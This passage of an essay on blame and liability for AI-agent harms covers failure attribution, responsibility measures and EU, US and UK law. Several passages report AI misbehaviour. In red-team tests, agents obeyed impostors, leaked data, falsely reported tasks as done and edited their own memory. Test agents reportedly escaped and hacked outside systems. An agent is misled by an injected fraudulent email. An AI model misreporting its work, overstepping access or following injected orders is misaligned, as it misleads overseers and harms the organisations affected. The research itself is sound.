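Operators can still be at fault, and some are careless. The Alabama lawyer who signed motions without checking a supervisor's citations could have found the false ones in minutes. Always protecting operators would be as crude a rule as always blaming them, and it would give them less reason to pay attention.

It is fair to blame an operator for missing an error if she had the information, time, competence and authority to catch it, but did not take reasonable care. These conditions apply the general tests of knowledge and control to someone whose job is to check a machine.

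An operator can catch an error only if she has information that could reveal it. The dietitian did not, because her screen didn't highlight the copied allergen entry. A system can also help by showing when it is likely to be wrong. A radiologist told Lee and colleagues that he wanted the AI to warn him when scan quality might limit its performance.

For blame to rest on the operator, she must have had enough time to make the particular decision along with everything else she had to do. A company can't show that she did by pointing out that nothing stopped her from taking longer if it also expected her to approve 240 changes before going home.

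Competence includes practice with failures. Htin argues that a company should be considered negligent if it trains people to use an AI system only when it works. The Air France pilots, for example, had little experience of flying without the automation. Some tasks are beyond anyone's competence. If a hospital buys a tool because it detects patterns in scans that doctors can't see, the hospital can't reasonably expect doctors to verify those patterns by eye.

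Finally, she must have been able to refuse or stop the system without being punished for reasonable caution. Htin describes social workers who use software to help decide child welfare cases. They have the formal power to overrule it, but people blame them for ignoring the data if they do so and a child is hurt, and also blame them if they follow it and it discriminates.

Vasquez mostly met these conditions. The road was lit, nothing blocked her view, she had trained on a closed course with dummy pedestrians, and she could brake at any time. The condition she met least well was competence, because hardly anyone can watch a nearly faultless machine for hours without losing focus. That would be a good excuse for a few seconds of daydreaming, but a poor one for streaming a show throughout the trip, if that is what she was watching, because she could have chosen not to. The difficulty of staying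 focused also counts against Uber, which could have planned for it.

Blame is harder to assign when a reviewer knows she can't do the job properly but approves the work anyway. She isn't to blame for missing an error she had no time to find. But by approving the work, she leads other people to believe that someone has checked it, and they may rely on that, as the product maker relied on the dietitian. If she warns her manager and he tells her to keep approving, most of the blame for that false assurance moves to him. If she says nothing, she keeps more of the blame, though less if she had good reason to think she would lose her job for speaking up.

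## Tracing the harm and dividing responsibility for it

An investigator has to know what the agent did, what each person saw and who set the system up in order to judge an operator or a reviewer fairly. Suppose a building firm uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers, and a clerk tells the agent to clear the week's invoices. A fraudster has broken into one supplier's email account and uses it to write that the supplier's bank details have changed. The agent proposes paying £40,000 into the new account, three employees approve the payment, and the money disappears. The firm has to find out how this happened before it can decide how much responsibility each contributor bears, and it will still have to use its own judgment even if the record is complete.

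### What to record at each handoff

A handoff is any point where one person or agent passes work to another. A provenance record has to hold much more than an ordinary activity log, which may hold only the final action, such as a transfer of £40,000 at 3:12 p.m.

| What to record | In the payment example | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The clerk's exact request | Whether anyone asked for this payment |
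| Inputs and their sources | The invoice, and the email about new bank details | Whether the agent invented the account number or copied it |
| Output | The proposed payment, as the agent passed it on | Whether anyone changed it later |
| Tool calls and results | A search of the supplier database, which returned the old account number | Whether the agent had the right number and ignored it |
| Set-up | The model version, prompts, tools and permissions, and who chose them | Who could have prevented the payment beforehand |
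| Identity and authority | The agent's own name, and the person it was acting for | Whether the clerk or the agent made each entry |
| Approval | What each reviewer's screen showed, how long she had, and any objection | Whether the reviewers had a fair chance to catch the error |

The first five rows mostly follow the format that *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used for TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failed runs by AI agents. The format describes software, so it has no separate field for a human approval. A firm would have to add one, or its record would show as little as Kilminster's signature on the Challenger recommendation.

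Failures are easier to trace when the record includes the inputs. Chen and colleagues had an AI system look for the cause of each failure, first with the full record and then without the inputs and the description of the set-up. With the full record, it named the right part of the system in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. Without that information, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. In the payment example, a log of outputs alone would show that the agent proposed the wrong account, but not that the number came from an email.

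Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, add that a record should cover what each party knew, or should reasonably have known, before the harm. Software rarely captures this. A colleague told the caterer's operations manager about the copied allergen entries, but no log of the agent's actions would contain that warning unless one of them wrote it down.

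Keeping such records costs money, and Hu and colleagues discuss the objection that this favours large firms. They reply that a lack of trust is what holds back the use of agents, and that such records would help to build trust. That may be true, but it doesn't help a small firm pay for the records. A cheaper option is to keep full records only for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments.

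### Whose name is on the action

Many agents work while logged in as a person. When the clerk signs in to the bank's website, the site gives her browser a token, a string of characters that identifies her for the next few hours. If she lets the agent use the token, the bank treats each of the agent's requests as hers. Its log will show that she entered the new account number at 3:12 p.m., even if she was at lunch. An investigator who relies on the log will question her about the agent's choice.

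If the agent can also use a reviewer's login, it could approve its own proposal, and the log would show a human approval that never happened. The firm can avoid both problems by giving the agent its own account, with narrower permissions than the clerk's, and recording in the log both the agent and the person it is acting for.

An agent can also be mistaken about whose orders it is following. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for two weeks, with email accounts, a chat server and their own virtual computers. Each agent had an owner, who had configured it and could change its permissions. Twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave, sometimes by impersonating other people. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and some disclosed sensitive information. A person could also pass as an agent's owner. The agents resisted some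 attempts, for example by refusing to help forge emails. Because the study was designed to find weaknesses, it shows that these failures can happen but not how often.

If a chat log holds only display names, an impostor's order will look like the owner's, so the log also has to show how the system verified each person's identity. It can't depend on the agent's own account of events. In several of Shapira and colleagues' cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed that it hadn't. The agents could also edit their own memory files and operating instructions, so an investigator needs a log that the agent can't write or alter.

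### How well software finds the mistake

Reading these records by hand is slow. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts spent 84 hours labelling 184 failures from 127 systems, mostly teams of AI agents answering difficult research questions. For each failure, they named the responsible agent and the step where it made the decisive error. Zhang and colleagues then tested whether language models could do the same, a task they called automated failure attribution. The collection of labelled failures, Who&When, became the standard test for this task.

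The best of Zhang and colleagues' three methods found the right step in about one case in seven. By October 2026, *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had raised this to about half. Its method maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then follows each suspicious step forward to check whether later steps repeated its error, made it worse or corrected it. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports nearly the same accuracy with a different method.

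Better models account for some of the improvement. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked Claude Opus 5 to find the error. In the longer, harder cases they tested, it named the right agent 82% of the time and the right step 36% of the time. The three methods that Zhang and colleagues tested had each found the right step in at most 9% of such cases.

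Accuracy is much higher when researchers plant the error, as Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *RecordRoute* when they trained and tested the same method on planted errors and on natural ones from TraceElephant.

| Method | Failures tested | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results | 184 natural | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues | The same 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
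| Deng and colleagues | 300 planted | 85.4% (89 cases) | 80.3% |
| Duan and colleagues | 6,257 planted | – | 90.9% |
| Duan and colleagues | 218 natural | – | 27.1% |

*ReCast* (2026) does somewhat better on one of the agent systems in TraceElephant, finding 36% of the decisive steps, but only 27% on another.

In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) compared planted and natural errors made by the same agent system. They identified the step where the error occurred in 81% of the planted cases and 31% of the natural ones. Length explains part of this difference, since their accuracy fell to 56% on planted cases with more than seven agent steps. Before testing, they removed a leftover field that revealed the planted step in 636 of 811 runs. The result for natural errors is the better guide to what a firm could expect, because the errors in real accidents aren't planted.

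Guo and colleagues also found that knowing where information came from helps only a little. In one of their examples, a program correctly identifies Braintree and Honolulu as the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the wrong answer spreads. A map of who used whose results would connect the two steps without showing which was wrong. When Guo and colleagues also checked how each agent had used what it received, accuracy rose by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points. In the payment example, the equivalent check would be to ask why the agent preferred an email to the supplier database.

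Handoff records can also make the search more efficient. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) used them to choose which steps a model should examine closely. The method was slightly more accurate than the best competing method in each main test, and the model processed 66% to 90% less text.

### Which mistake counts

These accuracy figures assume that each failure has one correct answer. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step that they thought had caused a failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16% were marked by all three, and 56% were marked by just one. The experts often disagreed because they had different ideas of what the agents should have done. So when a program's answer differs from the official one, the program may still have found a step that a competent investigator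 would call the cause.

The answer also depends on the rule used to attribute the failure. Zhang and colleagues look for the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In the payment example, this is the agent's decision to trust the email. Chen and colleagues instead look for the point at which failure became inevitable, so they attribute the failure to a later checker if it had the job of catching the mistake and missed it. If the firm applied this rule to its human reviewers, it would attribute the loss to whichever reviewer had the last chance to stop the payment.

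Chen and colleagues' rule is useful for repairing software because it identifies a check that failed, but using it to blame people would turn final reviewers such as the dietitian into moral crumple zones.

In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) goes further and argues that whoever receives an output is responsible for accepting it, because they were free to refuse it. He concludes that the agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for the agent, and that the end user has final responsibility for using the service at all. He accepts that blame may shift if somebody operated the agents under negligent policies. Burgess is right that an approval is a choice, but his argument holds only if the receiver had a real opportunity to refuse and some reason to do so, which the dietitian lacked.

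### Measuring a person's contribution

Suppose the firm now knows exactly what happened and wants to compare the contributors. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure in 2004 called the degree of responsibility. It starts by asking whether the harm would have happened without a particular person's act. If it would not, the act was decisive and the person's degree of responsibility is 1. If the harm would have happened anyway, count the fewest other things that would have to change before the act became decisive, and call this number *k*. The degree of responsibility is then

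1/(*k* + 1).

For example, if a committee approves a bad plan by 6 votes to 5, each of the six votes for it is decisive, so each of those six voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the vote is 11 to 0, five other people would have to change sides before any one vote decided the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. Someone whose act was not a cause has a degree of 0.

Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame also accounts for what the person believed before acting. It is the average of her degree of responsibility over the situations she thought possible, weighted by how likely she thought each was. In their example, one rifle in a firing squad of ten has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

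The economist Lloyd Shapley had a different problem in mind in 1953, which was how to divide the gains when people cooperate. His method also works for harms. Imagine the contributors joining one at a time, and charge the whole harm to the person whose arrival makes it possible. Repeat this for every order in which they could join. A person's Shapley value is the fraction of orders in which he or she gets the charge. For *n* contributors, the value for person *i* is

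φ(*i*) = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)].

Here *S* runs over every group that leaves out *i*, |*S*| is the number of people in the group, and *v* is 1 if a group is enough to cause the harm and 0 if it isn't. Unlike degrees of responsibility, which have no fixed total, Shapley values always add up to the whole harm.

### The wrong payment under different rules

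The agent proposed the payment and all three reviewers approved it. If the firm requires all three approvals, the payment depends on each of the four contributors, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. In the Shapley calculation, whoever joins last gets the charge. Each contributor is last in a quarter of the orders, so each gets a quarter of the charge.

If any two approvals are enough, the agent is still decisive, because there is no payment without a proposal. No single reviewer is decisive, because the other two approvals would have been enough. A reviewer's approval would have mattered only if one of the other two had refused, so *k* is 1 and each reviewer's degree is 1/2. In the Shapley calculation, the agent gets the charge whenever it joins third or fourth, which is half the time. The reviewers split the other half equally, so each gets 1/6.

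| Approvals required | Agent's degree | Each reviewer's degree | Agent's Shapley value | Each reviewer's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Any two | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Any one | 1 | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/12 |

The more spare approvals there are, the less each reviewer contributes by either measure. When any two approvals are enough, each reviewer can truthfully say that the payment would have gone ahead without her, which she could not say if the firm required all three. This is the familiar excuse that someone else would have done it. It is a poor excuse, and her degree of responsibility is accordingly 1/2 rather than 0.

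The rule also affects how many wrong payments get through. Suppose each reviewer independently catches 60% of wrong payments and refuses 5% of correct ones.

| Arrangement | Wrong payments that go through | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40% | 5% |
| Three reviewers, all must approve | 6% | 14% |
| Three reviewers, any two must approve | 35% | 0.7% |

Under the two-approval rule, three reviewers stop hardly more wrong payments than one does, but they refuse fewer payments by mistake. Requiring all three to approve makes sense for large payments that the firm can't reverse, where a delay costs much less than a loss.

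These figures depend on the reviewers making independent mistakes. If all three look at a screen that omits the supplier's old account number, they will probably all miss the change, and three approvals will be little better than one. Each may also check less carefully if she expects the others to catch any problem. The firm could instead have one reviewer confirm the bank details by telephone, another check the amount, and the third check that the supplier did the work. Each could still stop the payment, and it would be clear who should have caught a wrong account number, but nobody else would be checking for one.

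### Why a causal share is not a share of blame

When the firm requires all three approvals, the reviewers contribute equally to the loss and have the same degree of responsibility for it. But they could deserve very different amounts of blame. One may have known that the agent trusted emails about bank details, another may have had 90 seconds to decide, and the third may have called the number in the fraudster's email and heard a convincing answer.

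The degree of blame captures part of this difference. Suppose a reviewer is sure that her colleagues will approve, and thinks that one payment in a thousand is wrong. Her degree of blame for approving this payment is 0.001. If she had heard about the agent's weakness and thought one such payment in ten was wrong, her degree of blame would be 0.1.

A reviewer who never considers that a payment might be wrong has a degree of blame of 0, which rewards complacency. One can correct this by using the beliefs she should have had, but then someone must decide what those were. The measure also leaves out whether she could have refused without being punished. An investigator would have to ask these same questions about knowledge and control without any formula.

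Another problem is that the two-approval rule assigns half of the Shapley total to the agent, which is software that can't compensate anyone or deserve blame. If the firm ignores that half, it holds no person responsible for a large part of the harm. If it divides that half among the reviewers, it holds them responsible for a choice they didn't make.

A better candidate is the finance manager who let the agent act on emailed changes to bank details. Suppose the firm counts her decision as a separate contribution, since the agent could not have proposed the payment without it. The Shapley values become 7/20 each for the manager and the agent, and 1/10 for each reviewer. If the manager also answers for the agent, her share is 7/10. If she had only inherited the agent's original share, it would have been 1/2, even though her conduct is the same in both calculations.

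A firm could also reduce its employees' shares by describing the software differently. If the firm requires all three approvals, counting the agent as two programs, one that reads invoices and one that proposes payments, would lower each reviewer's Shapley value from 1/4 to 1/5. Carro and Lagnado similarly found that people blamed a user less when the story described the AI as two parts. Each reviewer's degree of responsibility would remain 1, which is a good reason to prefer that measure when deciding who must explain the payment.

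The agent's share should go to whoever could have controlled the behaviour that caused the harm. That might be the manager who set the permissions, the product maker that chose the default settings, or both. The calculation can't show who that was, but the record of who chose each setting can help.

### The responsibility tensor

Hu and colleagues try to combine causation, knowledge and human bearers of responsibility in one scheme. They begin by listing who developed, deployed or maintained each component, so that every part of the software can be traced to a person or company. This lets them assign the agent's share of responsibility to one of these parties, but the list doesn't settle which one when one company developed a component, another deployed it and a third maintained it.

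They then define a party's causal contribution as

κ = Pr(harm, given what happened) − Pr(harm, given what would have happened without the party's decisions).

A party's weight of responsibility must meet three conditions:

- It is proportional to κ if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero if not.
- It is above zero for anyone whose contribution was both real and foreseeable.
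- All the weights add up to 1, including a remainder for institutions.

The remaining responsibility falls on institutions that had the authority and capacity to close the gap, for example through certification or compensation, but failed to. The responsibility tensor is a table with an entry for each combination of party, harm and dimension of responsibility, such as law, professional standards or ethics. People agree in advance on a weight for each dimension, and the weighted sum of a party's entries gives its overall responsibility.

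The scheme has some advantages over the degree of blame. It judges foresight by what a reasonably informed person in the same role should have anticipated, so a complacent reviewer doesn't escape responsibility. Having to agree beforehand on how much each dimension matters also exposes disagreements about values that a single number would hide.

But in the payment example, the scheme assigns no responsibility to any of the three reviewers, even though they may all have been careless. Any two approvals are enough, so removing one reviewer's approval leaves the probability of the payment unchanged. Each reviewer's κ is therefore zero, and so is her weight. The same flaw clears both hunters when either bullet would have killed the bystander. Chockler and Halpern's measure avoids it because it takes into account what would have happened if a colleague had also refused.

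The three conditions also don't determine how much responsibility is left for institutions. If the firm requires all three approvals and everybody could have foreseen the loss, the three reviewers and whoever answers for the agent have equal weights. The conditions allow each of these four to bear 1/4 of the responsibility, which leaves nothing for institutions, or 1/8, which leaves half.

Hu and colleagues describe κ as a theoretical anchor that investigators can only approximate. Their experiments show only that software can often recognise a failing run before it ends. In their main example, a web-browsing agent types a badly aimed search, a pattern that preceded failure about half the time. They attribute the search to the developer of the agent's search skill, who didn't specify the skill's limits. When the agent later detours to an outside search engine, they attribute that to the platform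 operator. These attributions are reasonable, but people made them by interpreting the software's warnings, and the example doesn't assign numerical shares of responsibility.

### How a jury divided responsibility

Juries regularly have to put numbers on responsibility without a formula. *Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot, a system that steers and controls the car's speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. He dropped his phone and looked down for it while pressing the accelerator. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle with two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

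Tesla blamed the driver, McGee. The plaintiffs accepted that he was at fault but argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had exaggerated what it could do. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

These percentages don't match either causal measure. If the crash required both McGee's inattention and the failings the jury found in Tesla's conduct, each party has a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/2. Hu and colleagues' scheme would also treat them equally, assuming both could have foreseen such a crash. The jury's percentages reflect fault as well as causation, and the jury evidently thought McGee had behaved worse. It did not have to explain why it chose 67 percent instead of 60 or 75.

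The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's 33% came to about $43 million. It then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Punitive damages punish a defendant's conduct, so the percentages don't apply to them. Tesla therefore owed about three quarters of the total award, although it had only a third of the responsibility. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

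The plaintiffs also had trouble getting data that the car had captured around the time of the crash. Tesla said it could not find the data, and an expert working for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer. Without that data, the jury could have heard from McGee what he had been doing but could not have learned what Autopilot had detected.

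## Liability rules that do not depend on finding the guilty person

A court can award compensation to an injured person without deciding who is to blame. Several legal rules make a party pay because of its position, such as employer or manufacturer, even if it did nothing wrong itself. In the school-lunch case, an AI agent copied the wrong allergen entry and an employee, the dietitian, approved it. The pupil's parents could consider each of these rules.

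| Rule | Who pays | What the parents must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Employer liability | The caterer | An employee did something wrong at work, and this injured the pupil |
| Product liability | The maker of a defective product or component | The product was defective, and the defect injured the pupil |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | Whoever carries on the activity | The activity is unusually dangerous, and that danger injured the pupil |
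| Joint and several liability | Any one of the parties already liable | Nothing more, once two or more parties are liable for the same injury |

### When the mistake is the software's

Employer liability spares the parents from suing the dietitian, who probably couldn't pay. But they still have to show that an employee did wrong. A claim based on the dietitian's approval could fail, because her screen hid the copied entry. A claim based on the operations manager's conduct is much stronger, provided the parents find out about the warning he ignored. If nobody had warned him, the parents might have no employee's wrongdoing to base a claim on, because the agent that made the mistake is not an employee.

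In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) proposes closing this gap by having the law treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company that hires people to write summaries is liable for inaccuracies in those summaries, and he thinks it should remain liable if it replaces those people with software. Otherwise the law would reward companies for replacing people with software.

His proposal needs a test for when software does something wrong, because employers are not liable for every mistake their staff make. Courts usually compare the employee with a reasonably careful person in the same job. A careful menu planner would not copy one sauce's allergens to another, so on this test the caterer would be liable even if no human had been careless. The test is harder to apply to work that no person does, such as comparing thousands of suppliers in a minute.

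The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) describes a small case in which a Canadian tribunal reached a similar result. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline then refused the discount, arguing that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" and that the passenger should have followed a link to the correct policy. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and ordered it to pay about $812.

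In June 2026, according to Schneier, a German court rejected a similar argument about checking and held Google liable for its search engine's AI-written summaries. The court did not accept that users can check the summaries themselves, or that they generally know not to trust AI blindly. It regarded the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

Accepting that defence would have made every reader the final reviewer of Google's output. A reader's ability to check also does little to protect the person a summary describes. One of Google's summaries falsely identified the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender, and he is now suing in Ontario. He can't check the summary on behalf of everyone who searches for his name. The German ruling is consistent with punishing the Alabama lawyers who didn't check their citations, because those lawyers owed the court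 a duty to check and Google's users owe Google no such duty.

Schneier writes as though the ruling could still be overturned. He estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on five trillion searches a year and an error rate of about 10%. The true figure is lower if some searches produce no summary, but even a small fraction of 16,000 a second would expose Google to many claims.

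### Defective software in the European Union

A manufacturer has to pay for harm from a defective product even if it took every care. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends this rule to software, including AI systems, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. The parents would not need to find an engineer who had done something wrong.

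Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect. Courts consider how people will foreseeably use the product, including lapses of concentration, and a warning alone does not make a dangerous product safe. The maker of the menu-planning agent could not avoid liability by pointing out that the manual told dietitians to check every entry. A manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour. Andreas Matthias thought that the makers of learning machines could not be responsible for actions they couldn't predict. The Directive makes them pay for the harm such actions cause without declaring them blameworthy.

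Outsiders would struggle to prove a defect in an AI agent, so the Directive makes this easier. If the parents' claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the maker fails to comply. The court also presumes a defect if the product lacks logs that safety law requires. If the case is still too technical to prove, the parents need only show that a defect probably existed, or that it probably caused the injury. They do not have to explain how the AI system works, but the maker can try to prove them wrong.

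Someone else's contribution to the harm also does not reduce the maker's liability to the parents, so the maker can't pay less by showing that the dietitian approved the sheet. A court may reduce the compensation only if the injured person, or someone that person is responsible for, was also at fault.

The model developer is also liable if its model was a defective component. But a component maker is not liable if the defect came from the design of the whole product or from the product maker's instructions. The developer could argue that its model is good enough for drafting menus, and that the product maker chose to let it fill in allergen sheets unchecked.

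Any manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge of the time. Countries may remove this defence, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it while Germany keeps it. The defence would be weak in the school-lunch case, because developers have known for years that language models fill gaps with plausible errors.

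The caterer did not make the agent. *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), from the Austrian blog digitalhandwerk.rocks, says that a business doesn't become a manufacturer just by using AI internally. This seems right for software that a business buys, but the Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so a caterer that built its own agent might count as a manufacturer.

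The lunches the caterer makes are products too. Courts consider labelling when deciding whether a product is safe enough, and a meal whose allergen sheet omits sesame almost certainly isn't. The parents' simplest claim may therefore be against the caterer for a defective meal, and they might not have to mention AI.

The Directive would not help a business like the building firm that paid £40,000 to a fraudster. It provides compensation only to individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. A bank customer wrongly refused a loan by software would have to rely on other laws.

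In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims that do depend on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People who sue a deploying organisation for carelessness must therefore use ordinary national rules on fault.

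### When the new EU rules apply

The new product rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. In May, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the original date of 9 December. The old rules, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product, still apply to earlier products. An older agent can come under the new rules if an update or its own continued learning changes it substantially.

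A directive normally binds private companies only through national law, which the 27 member states must have in place by 9 December. Reed Smith reported in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished their laws and that twelve other countries had drafts. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, but on 4 December digitalhandwerk.rocks found that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. A victim's rights may therefore depend on the country for some time.

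Even where the law is ready, nobody yet knows how strictly it will apply to software. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that courts will have to decide which software errors entitle people to compensation.

### Dangerous activities and dangerous animals

Some activities stay dangerous however carefully people do them. In American law, for example, a company that blasts rock with explosives generally has to pay for the damage even if it took every reasonable precaution. Unlike liability for carelessness alone, such a rule would give even a careful company a reason to limit how many AI agents it runs. But a court is unlikely to consider planning school lunches unusually dangerous, since ordinary care makes it safe.

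People who keep dangerous animals have also long faced special rules. In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Farrar (2026) describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard to sort AI systems much as medieval English law sorted animals. The three would consider how much risk a system poses and whether anyone can be held accountable for it.

| | Someone is accountable | Nobody clearly is |
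|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | "Pomeranian", such as a city's advice chatbot: the owner corrects mistakes and compensates people | "Fox", such as an open model that thousands of developers copy and change: mostly tolerated, but a malicious or extremely careless creator could be liable |
| Higher risk | "Pit bull", such as software that prioritises emergency patients: closer regulation, and an owner who can be liable | "Wolf", such as agents that earn money and create more agents without human control: medieval England set out to eliminate its wolves |

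Separating danger from ownership, as the scheme does, is useful because every rule in the first table works only if the victim can find a defendant. The EU Directive lets countries set up compensation funds for victims who can't find one or whose defendant is insolvent.

The scheme is harder to apply to an agent whose risk depends on its permissions. The menu-planning agent counts as a Pomeranian while it suggests recipes, and perhaps as a pit bull once it fills in allergen sheets. The caterer can move it from one category to the other by changing a setting, and somebody would have to reclassify it each time.

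Farrar's example of a wolf-like agent is also doubtful. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stan (2026) reports in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that Anthropic's models also entered other organisations' systems during tests, and finds that nobody is sure who is liable. But everyone knew which company was running the test in each case, so the agents were more like escaped pit bulls than wolves.

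Even a known owner may not have to pay. The EU Directive does not entitle companies to compensation for break-ins. A company suing for negligence would have to show that the developer was careless in containing its model, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. Criminal hacking laws usually require intent to break in, and apparently no human intended to.

The rule for dangerous activities fits tests of a model's hacking skills better than it fits school lunches. The developer benefits from the tests, knows that the main danger is the model escaping, and decides how often to run them. But it is uncertain whether a court would extend the rule this far.

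### Collecting from one party for all of them

Suppose the pupil's treatment and care cost €200,000, and a court would assign 50% of this to the caterer, 30% to the product maker and 20% to the model developer. If each company owed only its own share, the parents would have to collect from all three, and would lose €60,000 if the product maker had gone bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, they can collect the whole €200,000 from the caterer. The caterer must then try to recover €60,000 from the product maker and €40,000 from the developer.

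The companies can therefore argue about percentages after the family has been paid, and they bear the risk that one of them can't pay. The EU Directive requires joint and several liability when two or more businesses are liable under it for the same damage. American states vary in their rules, and in the Key Largo crash case Tesla owed only its own 33% of the compensation.

### Blaming the software and blaming the reviewer

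California has adopted a much narrower rule. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It would stop both the caterer and the product maker from arguing that the agent had copied the entry on its own.

The parents would still have to prove the rest of their case. The California Senate Judiciary Committee also knew of no defendant who had won by making the argument the law now bars. The law is therefore mainly a precaution, though a sensible one if companies start to claim that their agents are separate legal persons.

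Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that the bill would exclude evidence of what caused a harm and who else was at fault, but the final text expressly allows it. A product maker in California can't blame its agent, but it can still blame the dietitian, and it may pay less if a jury agrees that she was careless. The EU rule protects people in her position better, because the maker gains nothing in the parents' case by accusing her.

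The United Kingdom has gone further for self-driving cars. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a "user-in-charge" is someone who sits in a position to control a car while an authorised self-driving feature is controlling it. With some exceptions, that person commits no offence through the way the car drives, but a criminal defendant who relies on this protection must prove that they qualify. Each authorised car must also have a company responsible for how it drives, and a public register names that company, as SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains. Under a 2018 Act, insurers compensate the victims of accidents involving automated vehicles, according to Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability*.

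Prosecutors in Tempe did nearly the opposite when they charged the driver and not Uber. The Act would probably not have protected Vasquez, because she was supervising a test car. But it would stop a company from selling a car as self-driving and leaving its customers to face prosecution for the car's mistakes.

A similar law could name a company to answer for an office agent and protect employees who used the agent as instructed. Somebody would have to decide in advance what the agent can safely do alone, which is probably harder for general office work than for motorway driving.

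Although the Act is law, this protection for British drivers is not yet in force. Under its *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme*, the government plans to implement the Act in 2027. The rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect earlier, on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force*.

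### Who can still avoid paying or explaining

The parents can be compensated without learning why their child ended up in hospital. Rules that don't require proof of fault can make an explanation less likely, because nobody has to prove who ignored a warning. If the parents sue over a defective meal, the operations manager's conduct may never come up. The EU's disclosure rules help during a lawsuit, but a company can end the lawsuit by settling, as AECL did when a patient's lawyer was about to question its staff. Someone other than the claimant, such as a food inspector, needs the power to keep investigating after the company has paid.

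Insurance makes it more likely that victims will be compensated, but it can also weaken the incentive to prevent harm. Suppose the caterer's agent causes an average of €100,000 of harm a year, and an extra check costing €20,000 would halve it. An uninsured caterer would be €30,000 better off with the check. If the caterer pays a fixed premium instead, the check saves the insurer €50,000 and leaves the caterer €20,000 worse off. Insurers can correct this by charging less to customers who add the check, or by making customers pay the first part of every claim. But insurers first have to learn which checks work, and they have had little time to collect data on claims involving AI agents.

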